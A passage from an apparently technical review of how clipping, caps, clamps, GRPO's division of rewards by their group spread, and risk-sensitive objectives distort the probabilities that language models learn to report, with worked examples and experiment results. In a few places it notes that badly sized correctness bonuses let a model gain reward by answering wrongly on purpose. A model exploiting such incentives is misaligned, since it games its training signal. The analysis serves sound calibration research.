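For small d, H(d) is close to d(1 + ln(1/d)), and the condition simplifies to d < eε, where e is about 2.718. Any report between 1 − ε and 1 has a worse expected score than a report of 1, because the penalty for being wrong is already at the floor and moving up to 1 only raises the reward for being right. Solving the exact condition gives the following thresholds.

| Score floor | Floor probability ε | Belief above which the best report is 1 |
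|---|---|---|
| −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.973 |
| −2.30 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| −1.61 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| −1.39 or higher | 0.25 or more | 0.50 |

The same pattern holds in reverse for low beliefs, so with a floor at ln 0.1, a belief below 0.24 leads to a report of 0. The last row follows from the ratio H(d)/d, which falls as the doubt d grows and reaches its smallest value, 2 ln 2 = ln 4, when the belief is one half. Claiming certainty is therefore best for every belief if the floor is above −ln 4, or about −1.39.

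A clip to [−1, 1] is such a floor when the score uses natural logarithms. The upper limit has no effect because the logarithmic score is never positive, but the lower limit corresponds to a floor probability of 0.37. A reporter with a belief of 0.6 expects −0.67 from an honest report and −0.40 from a report of 1. The clipped score then only rewards guessing correctly, with 0 for the right guess and −1 for the wrong one. With base-10 logarithms, the same clip puts the floor probability at 0.1, and beliefs between 0.24 and 0.76 still lead to honest reports.

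The reporter's gain from misreporting also depends on the floor, ε. The gain is greatest, at roughly ε points, when the reporter's doubt equals ε. With a floor of 0.001, the gain is so small that the reporter may never learn to misreport if training is noisy. With a floor of 0.1, a reporter with a belief of 0.9 gains 0.095 points by claiming certainty, which is much easier to learn.

Floors also arise when forecasters cannot lose money. Suppose a forecaster receives a fee of five dollars plus one dollar per point of the logarithmic score, and never has to pay anything back. The score then has a floor at −5, so a risk-neutral forecaster reports 1 for any belief above about 0.98. If the fee is only one dollar, the floor is at −1 and the forecaster maximises expected payment by always reporting 0 or 1.

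The quadratic score is no safer if its floor lies inside its range. Let 1 − (y − r)² have a floor at m, with m below one half. A report of 1 earns q + (1 − q)m on average and an honest report earns 1 − q(1 − q). The difference is

(1 − q)(q − (1 − m)),

which is positive when the belief exceeds 1 − m. A floor at 0.2 therefore turns every belief above 0.8 into a claim of certainty, and a floor at one half or higher does so for every belief above one half.

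A binding floor leaves an empty band next to a spike at 0 or 1 in a histogram of reports. With a floor at ln 0.1, the band runs from 0.76 to 1, so a report of 1 shows only that the belief was above 0.76.

### A cap makes reports pile up

Suppose the logarithmic score cannot exceed ln 0.9, perhaps because a sponsor has limited the largest bonus. A reporter who says 0.95 then earns no more for being right than one who says 0.9, and loses more for being wrong. Reporters whose belief is above 0.9 therefore report 0.9, those whose belief is below 0.1 report 0.1, and the rest report honestly. For the quadratic score 1 − (y − r)², a cap at 0.96 limits reports to between 0.2 and 0.8 in the same way, because a report of 0.8 reaches the cap when the event happens.

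A low enough cap on the score makes the reports worthless. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 under the quadratic score and −0.69 under the logarithmic score, whatever the outcome. If the cap is at or below that value, reporting 0.5 guarantees the maximum score, so forecasters have no reason to report anything more informative, whatever they believe.

### Clamping the report

A report clamp moves the stated probability to the nearest value in a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, then scores it in the usual way under either outcome. If the reporter's belief lies inside the range, the honest report is still the best one, because it beats every other report under the original score and the clamp only removes some of the alternatives. If the belief lies above 0.99, the expected score rises as the report increases to 0.99 and then stays level, so 0.99, 0.995 and 1 are equally good. The recipient should therefore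 read any report of 0.99 or more as "at least 0.99".

A floor and a clamp can give the same penalty for a confident error but different scores for a confident success. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the reporter gives a probability of 1. If the event doesn't happen, both methods give ln 0.001. If it does, the floored score is 0 and the clamped score is ln 0.999. The clamp scores a report of 1 exactly like a report of 0.999, while the floor gives it a higher score than 0.999 when the event happens and the same penalty when it doesn't.

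*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with the logarithmic score. It describes limiting the confidence r to between 0.001 and 0.999 and argues that the loss of information at the ends is negligible. The formula in the appendix does not quite match this description. It scores a correct answer as ln max(r, 0.001) and a wrong one as ln min(1 − r, 0.999), which limits r only at the low end. A wrong answer with full confidence would still score minus infinity, so anyone who adopts the method should limit r on both sides before taking the logarithm.

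They also rescale the reward, rather than clip it, to run from −1 to 1. A linear function maps the whole range of clamped scores, from −6.91 to −0.001, onto the new range. This linear rescaling does not change which report is best. The description "rewards in [−1, 1]" alone could therefore mean either a harmless rescaling or a clip that removes all information about confidence.

The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which costs more information than the clamp does. Tan and colleagues prove that, when only certain values are available, one of the two on either side of the belief is best under a proper score. The nearer one does not always win. A statement of 10, which the clamp turns into 0.999, beats a statement of 9 only if

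q · ln(0.999/0.9) > (1 − q) · ln(0.1/0.001),

that is, for beliefs above about 0.978. The corresponding boundary between 8 and 9 is about 0.855, so a 9 can stand for any belief from 0.855 to 0.978. Finer steps would narrow this interval.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues give no bonus for correct answers. Their procedure does not need one, because the model writes its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model states its confidence. The model therefore cannot gain reward by learning to answer wrongly on purpose. If training also changed the answer, their rescaled reward would need a bonus of at least 2 points, since its range is 2.

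Tan and colleagues combine a clamp with a bonus. In the last row of the table of accuracies, the logarithmic score has a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. Limiting the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 gives the weighted score a range of exactly 1, and a one-point bonus then removes the remaining incentive to answer wrongly. Tan and colleagues note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proposed a truncated logarithmic score in 1966.

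A clamp can also stop a network from correcting an extreme report if the network learns by differentiating the score directly instead of comparing sampled reports. Beyond the limit, the clamped score is flat, so its derivative is zero. A network that has drifted to 0.9999 when its belief should be 0.6 therefore gets no gradient to move it back towards the range. One remedy is to use an output function that produces only values inside the range, so that no output reaches the region where the score is flat.

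Some methods that their designers call clipping are really clamps. *CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one by the model's confidence, which it limits to between 0.8 and 1 in both cases. This confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text in its response, not a number the model states.

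Without the limit, training on difficult questions collapsed within a few steps, and the model produced only wrong answers with very low confidence. Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to dividing rewards by their spread, which can turn a mild penalty into a reward. With the limit, training was stable, and a three-billion-parameter model reached 64.3% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 63.1% for ordinary training.

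The method suits its purpose of improving answers, but it would not work for stated probabilities. If a model earned r for a correct answer and −r for a wrong one, its expected reward would be r(2q − 1), so it would do best to state 1 whenever it was more likely right than wrong. With the limit at 0.8, it would still state 1 in those cases, and when it was more likely wrong than right, every report from 0 to 0.8 would be equally good.

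### Scores that fit inside the limits

Clipping has no effect on a score that always stays within the limits. The quadratic score 1 − (y − r)² lies between 0 and 1, and the same score written as a penalty, −(y − r)², lies between −1 and 0. The reward used by Damani and colleagues is 1 − (1 − r)² for a correct answer, between 0 and 1, and −r² for a wrong one, between −1 and 0. Clipping to [−1, 1] therefore changes none of the three.

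The effect of clipping depends on the score's scale. Summing the squared error over both outcomes gives a penalty of −2(y − r)², which can reach −2. Clipping it at −1 puts a floor halfway up the range, and a reporter then does best by reporting 0 or 1, whatever their belief. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is −0.42 for reporting 0.7 and −0.30 for reporting 1. Ye and colleagues use a quadratic score of this form and point out that it needs no floor. A training library that clipped rewards to [−1, 1] by default would impose a floor at −1 and so reward false certainty.

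Multiplying a reward before clipping it has the same effect. In one experiment, Bani-Harouni and colleagues multiply their rescaled reward by five to spread the values out. This is harmless on its own, but later clipping the result to [−1, 1] would cut off most of the range.

A clipped logarithmic score can still reward dishonest reports when correct answers earn a bonus. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 + ln r and a wrong one ln(1 − r), with the total clipped to [−1, 1]. The bonus lowers the floor probability for correct answers to 0.14 but leaves it at 0.37 for wrong ones. Honest reporting then has the highest expected score only for beliefs between about 0.31 and 0.35. The best report is 0 for lower beliefs and 1 for higher ones.

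### Rescaling instead of clipping

A designer can keep rewards small by multiplying them by a positive factor that does not depend on the report or the outcome. This does not change which report is best. The factor can differ between questions, as long as the designer fixes it before the model responds.

He and colleagues use this method for the model that may decline to answer. They multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where t is the target in the prompt and b is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t, an error costs t and declining earns 0, so no penalty exceeds one point. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns

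(1 − t)^(b−1) · (q − t)

on average. This is positive exactly when q exceeds t, whatever the value of b. Clipping the original penalty at −1 would have bounded it too, but answering would then earn 2q − 1 for every target above one half. The model would answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong, whether the user asked for 60% accuracy or 90%.

The factor changes how much each question influences training, but not the best decision on any question. In He and colleagues' experiments, fixing b at 1 made it harder for the model to learn when to decline, because it shrinks the rewards most at high targets. Fixing b at 0 risked the instability they wanted to avoid. They therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

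As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the four-billion-parameter model went from declining 19% of questions to declining 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but 81% is still short of the 90% required at the highest target.

Rescaling cannot make an infinite penalty finite, so reports must be clamped before a logarithmic score is rescaled. If they are clamped to between ε and 1 − ε, the score can then be divided by its range, ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Any bonus for correctness must be multiplied by the same factor as the score, or checked again to confirm that it covers the score's range. Schemes that convert the score into a chance of winning a prize also need it to be bounded.

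| Operation | Effect on reports | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the logarithmic score at ln ε, with ε below 0.25 | Beliefs within about eε of certainty lead to 0 or 1 | Clamp the report to between ε and 1 − ε |
| Clip of the natural logarithmic score to [−1, 1] | Every belief leads to 0 or 1 | Clamp the report, then rescale the score along a straight line |
| Floor at m on the quadratic score 1 − (y − r)², with m below one half | Beliefs above 1 − m lead to 1, and beliefs below m lead to 0 | Remove the floor, since the score is already bounded |
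| Cap on either score | Reports pile up where the cap starts to bind | Multiply the whole score by a smaller constant |
| Keeping only the sign of the score | Quadratic: all reports between 0 and 1 tie; logarithmic: every belief leads to 0 or 1 | Use the unclipped quadratic score |
| Report clamp | Honest inside the range; reports beyond it are indistinguishable | Widen the range if extreme probabilities matter |
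| Clip to [−1, 1] of the quadratic score or the reward of Damani and colleagues | None, unless someone has doubled or rescaled the score | None needed |
| Correctness bonus smaller than the range of the score | Honest confidence, but deliberate errors can pay | Raise the bonus, shrink the score or hold the answer fixed |
| Multiplying all rewards for a question by a factor fixed in advance | None | None needed |

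## Dividing rewards by their spread within a group

Multiplying every reward for a question by the same factor does not distort reports if the designer fixes the factor in advance. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, instead divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which it calculates after the outcome is known. This standard deviation is usually larger under one outcome than under the other, so dividing by it can push reported probabilities to 0 or 1 even when the reward is a strictly proper score.

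### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO adds one step to the standard method described in the first section. The model again gives a group of G reports on one question, so all the reports share one outcome. G is between 4 and 32 in the systems discussed below. The algorithm first subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The added step then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards plus a tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero. This gives each response's advantage, which determines how much more or less probable training makes that response.

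Suppose 70% of events of some kind happen, and the model reports 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for one of them. The table gives the advantages under the quadratic score, before and after dividing by the spread. The averages weight the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3, as training on many such events would.

| Report | Mean subtracted, event happens | Mean subtracted, it does not | Average | Also divided, event happens | Also divided, it does not | Average |
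|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | 0.015 | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.38 |

Subtracting only the group's mean reward gives the honest report of 0.7 the highest average advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation as well gives 0.9 the highest, and training then makes reports of 0.7 slightly rarer. The standard deviation is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not, so the division increases the gain from overconfidence about three times as much as the penalty for it.

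Subtracting the mean is harmless because the algorithm subtracts the same amount from every reward in the group. That amount depends on the outcome, but a proper score stays proper when such a term is subtracted. The update does shrink, because each reward is included in the mean subtracted from it. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any group of G reports with G at least two, the expected update is exactly (1 − 1/G) times what it would be without the subtraction. With four reports, the model therefore learns three quarters as fast, in the same direction.

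### The tilted target

Dividing by a spread that differs between outcomes gives each outcome a weight of one over its spread, so the rule for weighted outcomes applies. Let q(k) be the belief in outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's current reports would receive if k occurred. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a large group, the average update is the one a proper score would produce if the belief were proportional to

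q(k) / (σ(k) + ε).

If the belief is 0.7 and the spread is twice as large under "no" as under "yes", the weights are 1 for "yes" and 1/2 for "no". The target is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. The target equals the belief only when the spread is the same under every outcome. A large ε would make the divisors more alike, but Ye and colleagues' experiments use one millionth, which is far too small to help. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had earlier derived the formula for yes-or-no events in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*.

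### Why the reports keep moving

The spreads depend on the model's current reports, so the target moves as the model learns. A short calculation shows where this leads. Suppose that the reports in a group lie close to their mean m, with standard deviation s. Near m, any smooth proper score rises with the report at a rate k(m)(1 − m) if the event happens and falls at a rate k(m)m if it does not. The spread of the scores is therefore k(m)(1 − m)s in the first case and k(m)ms in the second. Dividing by it cancels everything that distinguishes the two slopes. A report r then has an advantage of (r − m)/s if the event happens and −(r − m)/s if it does not, which averages to

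(2q − 1)(r − m)/s.

For any belief above one half, this favours the highest report in the group, wherever the group lies. The division turns the proper score into the improper linear score, under which the best report is always 0 or 1. This requires closely spaced reports and a negligible ε, but not a large group. In a group of two, the reports need not be close. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so the higher report wins whenever the event happens, however small the gap between the reports.

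The tilted target leads to the same result. When reports are closely spaced, the target odds are the model's believed odds multiplied by its currently reported odds. A model that believes 0.7 and reports about 0.7 has a target of 0.84. Once its reports reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and once they reach 0.93, it rises to 0.97. The target matches the current report only when the belief is exactly one half.

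Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a positive feedback loop. They simulated groups of 1,000 reports on an event with probability 0.7, using the logarithmic score. When the reports were spread evenly over the scale, dividing by the spread had little effect, because the spread was similar whether or not the event happened. When the reports clustered around 0.7, the division overstated the advantage of reports that were too high, and the overstatement was larger when they clustered near 1. The pattern was the same with the quadratic score.

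The tilt can also pull a forecast towards 0.5. If the spread were twice as large under "yes", a belief of 0.7 would have a target of 0.54. This can happen early in training, when a model still gives low probabilities to a likely event. If its reports cluster around 0.3 and its belief is 0.7, the target is 0.5. For a yes-or-no event this is temporary, because the target rises as the reports move up towards it.

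With several possible outcomes, the tilt can move probability between them in other ways. For beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and relative spreads of 1, 2 and 1, the targets are 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24, so the third outcome now ranks above the second. Ye and colleagues prove that the tilt never flattens a forecast if more probable outcomes always have equal or smaller spreads.

Their formula describes a single update with the weights frozen, and does not identify an objective that the whole training run maximises. It also assumes a large group whose members have all seen the same evidence, whereas a model that searches for news may find different articles each time. Small groups can behave irregularly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* studies a reward for diverse answers, which is not a scoring rule, and finds that the division shifts the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and that the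 shift neither rises nor falls steadily with group size. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether complete training runs end in overconfidence.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first used a task with known probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, drew each category's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and drew each question's yes-or-no answer at that rate. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable numbers to choose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score, which stays finite over this range.

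When rewards were divided by their spread, the model ended up reporting 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, almost exactly the error expected from total collapse, because rates above one half average about 0.75 and the model reported 0.99 for them. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to predict the results of biological experiments. Researchers had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. For each question, the model sampled four reports of the probability, as a whole percentage from 1 to 99, that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell. The test covered genes absent from the training data.

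| Training method | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the other rewards | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

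Accuracy, the share of events for which the report was on the correct side of one half, hardly differs between methods, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the collapse. Some of the damage is visible in how the reports rank events. The chance that an event that happened received a higher report than one that did not happen fell from 0.82 to 0.75 in the synthetic task and from 0.72 to 0.69 in the CRISPR task.

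The CRISPR comparison slightly overstates the error a careful engineer would get with GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four methods at the training step where the other three performed best, although GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall earlier. The figure of 0.292 reflects GRPO's trend as training continued, and stopping sooner might have given a smaller error.

They also tested a third kind of clipping, separate from the score limits and the report clamp of the previous section. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. To keep these updates small, they take the ratio of each piece of text's new probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and stop rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. In the synthetic task, the three methods that do not divide kept calibration error at or below 0.008 with both the usual limit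 of 0.2 and an extreme one of 0.001. The CRISPR runs all used this kind of clipping too. In these experiments, limiting how far the model moved in one round did not change where it ended up.

Ye and colleagues made the comparison on real events, training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched an archive of news available on the forecast date, could run calculations, and gave a probability for each possible outcome. It forecast most events on several dates, which made 3,965 training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. For each of two scores, they trained one model with the division and one without, but otherwise identically. After 39 training steps, they compared the models on 3,188 forecasts of later events.

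| Score used as reward | Division | Quadratic penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Quadratic | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The quadratic penalty adds the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and an invalid forecast counts as 2. Invalid forecasts account for slightly more than half of the difference in the first pair. Without them, the penalties would be about 0.71 and 0.67. The second pair is clearer evidence because both models produced few invalid forecasts. In that pair, the model trained with the division did worse than the untrained model, whose penalty was 0.731. The score floor used in the logarithmic runs also rewards certainty, but it was the same in both.

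Dividing rewards by their spread significantly worsened both scores, but not accuracy, on the forecasts that were valid for both models in a pair. Ye and colleagues then split the quadratic penalty into reliability, which measures how far stated probabilities differ from observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Most of the harm was to reliability, because the models had become too confident. The statistical tests account for variation between events but not between training runs.

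In the main version, trained without the division, the model's quadratic penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Much of this gain came from better reporting, the skill that the division damages. Given the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's, whereas the articles found by the trained model lowered various readers' penalties by only 0.011 to 0.016.

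An earlier comparison had a similar result. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the quadratic score and groups of four. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. These shares alone don't prove overconfidence, since some market questions are nearly certain, but one response described an event's probability as "almost zero" and then reported 0.000.

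Without the division, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote ungrammatical fragments. Turtel and colleagues made such text less common by penalising gibberish and missing explanations and by limiting length. In a larger run with these safeguards, training without the division reduced the model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.054.

### When the model rates its own answers

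The damage should be smaller when a model states its confidence in its own answers. Each response then has its own outcome, so one group can contain both correct and incorrect answers, and the algorithm divides both by the same number. The division still distorts confidence if the model cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that it is right 50% of the time on half of the questions and 90% on the others, but they all look alike to it. The honest confidence is 0.70. If correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, the spreads are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3, and the weighted target is

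(0.5/0.5 + 0.9/0.3) / (1/0.5 + 1/0.3) = 0.75.

A forecasting question is the extreme case, in which every response in the group is right or wrong together.

The division can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. If a group contains only two reward values and a fraction f of the responses receive the higher one, the advantages are √((1 − f)/f) and −√(f/(1 − f)), whatever the two values are. With three correct answers and one error, they are 0.58 and −1.73, whether the penalty for the error is 1 point or 99. He and colleagues use this to explain the failure of an earlier attempt to train a model to decline questions, in which the penalties depended on the accuracy the user required. Most groups contained only one or two reward values, so the model received almost no information about the required accuracy. When they reproduced that attempt, the model declined about equally often whatever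 accuracy was required. Their own method leaves out the division and does respond to the required accuracy.

### Which adjustments are safe

A divisor is safe if it does not depend on the outcome of the question being scored. The simplest choice is a constant. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group mean and multiplies every result by 6. A single running scale for all questions, computed from earlier batches, is also safe. Keeping a separate running scale for each question is unsafe because the question has the same recorded outcome each time it returns, so its scale gradually comes to depend on that outcome.

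Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch is nearly safe. *REINFORCE++* (2025) argues that this standard deviation approaches a constant as the batch grows, for example to 1,024 responses, so the bias disappears. With only a few questions in the batch, each outcome still affects the divisor. The division also enlarges advantages and updates that should shrink as a model nears its best policy. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) therefore removes batch-wide division, which improved results on a test of competition mathematics.

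Subtracting a baseline without dividing by the spread is safe too. RLOO's baseline also removes the factor of 1 − 1/G, and PPO's comes from a second network that does not receive the outcome as input.

A designer can still scale each question separately, because the scoring rule gives every report's score under both outcomes. The designer can calculate the standard deviation of the group's scores under each outcome, then divide by the average of the two, whichever outcome occurred. Under the quadratic score, the report nearest the belief then still has the highest expected reward. In the first example, the divisor would be 0.112. No published experiment has tested this option.

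Another approach is to score reports against a probability instead of an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trains small models with GRPO on 512 Polymarket questions and treats the current market price as the true probability, so the reward no longer depends on a random yes or no. But if questions that look alike to the model have different prices, dividing by the group's spread moves closely spaced reports towards the median price instead of the mean. The model also learns any errors in the market price. Bereket and Leskovec object that reliable probabilities may not be available in advance, and that such training gives a model less opportunity to improve on them.

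*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that, in reasoning tasks, dividing rewards by their spread adapts the size of each update to the question and can speed up learning while questions differ greatly. When a problem has a fixed correct answer, the reward depends only on the response, so using a different divisor for each question changes how much that question counts but not which answer is best. The distortion arises when designers apply the method to events whose outcomes are uncertain.

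Developers of forecasting systems have mostly dropped the division. Damani and colleagues left it out because doing so might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, removed it to stabilise training when rewards vary little. The forecasting company Mantic also omits it, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, and uses the quadratic score with groups of eight.

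Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, omitted this division to preserve the incentives of a proper score. For the same reason, they removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which would trade forecast quality against similarity to that model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model with each of five strictly proper scores, keeping all other settings the same. Calibration error fell from 0.110 before training to 0.043 with the logarithmic score and 0.057 with the quadratic score, but only to 0.095 with a score that concentrates its incentives near a probability of one half. Honest reporting is optimal under all five scores, but they differ in how strongly they correct errors at different probabilities, which affects what a model learns in a limited number of training steps.

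## Optimising the worst or the best outcomes instead of the average

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average that the algorithm maximises, rather than changing the score as curves, clips and divisors do. A designer worried about rare disasters trains the system on its worst results, which usually pulls reported probabilities towards 0.5. A designer who plans to keep only the best of several attempts trains it on its best results. This rewards the system for giving several conflicting reports, because only the highest-scoring one counts.

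### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.1 it averages only the worst tenth. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied CVaR to language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, later trained a single model that lets the user choose α for each request. They focus on rare but severely harmful text, which many safe responses can outweigh in an average.

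Suppose a reporter has a belief q above one half, and the score treats the two outcomes alike. Any report above 0.5 then scores lower if the event does not happen, so the worst cases are the non-events, which have probability 1 − q. If α is larger than 1 − q, the worst fraction α contains all the non-events and some of the events. Non-events make up a share (1 − q)/α of it. The reporter maximises the expected score within this fraction, and because the score is proper, the best report is the event's share, 1 − (1 − q)/α. If this number is below 0.5, the best report is 0.5, because going lower would make the events the worst cases instead. Hence

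r = max(1/2, 1 − (1 − q)/α).

For a belief below one half, the best report is the smaller of 1/2 and q/α.

| Belief | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.9 |

Every belief between α/2 and 1 − α/2 leads to a report of 0.5. With α = 0.1, that band runs from 0.05 to 0.95, so readers learn little from most forecasts. They can recover the belief from a report r above 0.5, using 1 − α(1 − r), but they cannot recover a belief inside the band.

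### The most uncertain distribution allowed

The same result follows from a more general one. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a second definition of CVaR, as the lowest expected return under any permitted reweighting of the outcomes. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), a reweighting may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. If the believed probability of an event is 0.7 and α = 0.8, its permitted probabilities therefore run from 0.625 to 0.875.

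In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) consider someone who knows only that the true distribution lies in some set and wants the best worst-case expected score. They prove that, for a strictly proper score and under broad conditions on the set, the best report is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. Entropy here means the expected penalty of an honest report, which is p(1 − p) for the quadratic penalty (y − r)² and Shannon's entropy for the logarithmic one. Both are largest at p = 0.5.

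To prove this for a yes-or-no event, suppose the permitted probabilities run from a to b, with a above 0.5. A report of a scores higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, so its expected score is lowest when the probability is a. Any other report has a lower expected score at that probability, so its worst case is worse. If the range includes 0.5, a report of 0.5 gets the same score whether or not the event happens, and any other report has a lower expected score when the probability is 0.5.

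With more than two outcomes, the reporter multiplies the probabilities of the less likely ones by 1/α, up to a common ceiling. Beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become reports of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 at α = 0.8. At α = 0.5 they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the reports no longer show which outcome the reporter considers most likely. Grünwald and Dawid stress that they neither advocate nor criticise this way of deciding.

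### Where the worst cases come from

The formula assumes that the worst cases come from events with the same belief. If a designer applies CVaR to a whole batch of questions, the effect is different. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula for CVaR,

the maximum over η of η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)],

where Z is the return. Since max(η − Z, 0) equals η minus the smaller of Z and η, maximising CVaR means maximising the average return under a cap at η, with the cap itself adjusted to suit α. As with any score cap, reports are then honest up to some limit c and pile up there.

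Suppose that beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cases score below the cap if the belief is between 1 − c and c, or if the belief is more extreme and the less likely outcome happens. Their share is (2c − 1) + (1 − c)² = c². This share equals α at the best cap, so the limit c is √α for any α above one quarter. At α = 0.8 the limit is 0.89, so a belief of 0.7 leads to an honest report here, although on its own it would lead to a report of 0.625.

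Liu and colleagues score the model on the worst fraction of its responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. For a forecasting question with a recorded outcome, the best policy under this objective is to give the honest report every time, apart from the effect of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model always gives the same report to questions that look alike, the worst fraction on each question has the same score as the rest, so the objective equals the ordinary expected score. If the reports vary, the worst fraction scores less than the mean, so the objective falls below the expected score.

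Their algorithm may lose this protection because it trains a second network to predict the threshold η from the prompt and α. If that network cannot predict the outcome, it will set the same threshold for questions that look alike, however they turned out. The worst cases then include unlucky outcomes, and the first formula applies again.

When a model rates its own answers, some responses to the same prompt can be right and others wrong, so even the exact objective distorts confidence. A one-point bonus for correctness makes this worse, because every correct answer then scores at least as high as every wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, and the distortion no longer stops at 0.5. A model that is right 70% of the time on each question does best to state a confidence of 0.25 at α = 0.4 and zero at α = 0.3.

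### Penalising the variance and learning the whole distribution

A mean-variance objective subtracts some multiple v of the variance from the average score. Under the quadratic score, the two possible scores differ by 2r − 1, so the variance is q(1 − q)(2r − 1)². Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

r = 1/2 + (q − 1/2) / (1 + 4v · q(1 − q)).

With v = 1, a belief of 0.7 leads to a report of 0.61, and a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.79. Different beliefs always lead to different reports, so anyone who knows v can recover the belief from the report.

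Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, while most methods estimate only the mean. This doesn't distort reports as long as the system chooses the action with the highest mean. Under the quadratic score, a system that believes 0.7 then reports 0.7. If it instead ranks reports by the average of their worst 30% of returns, it reports 0.5. An auditor therefore needs to check both what the network learns and the rule that selects actions.

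Some distributional methods represent returns by N equally spaced quantiles and average them to get the mean. For a yes-or-no event, this rounds the belief to the nearest multiple of 1/N. Five quantiles would turn a belief of 0.75 into 0.8, but with 200 quantiles the error is at most 0.0025.

### Adding scores together

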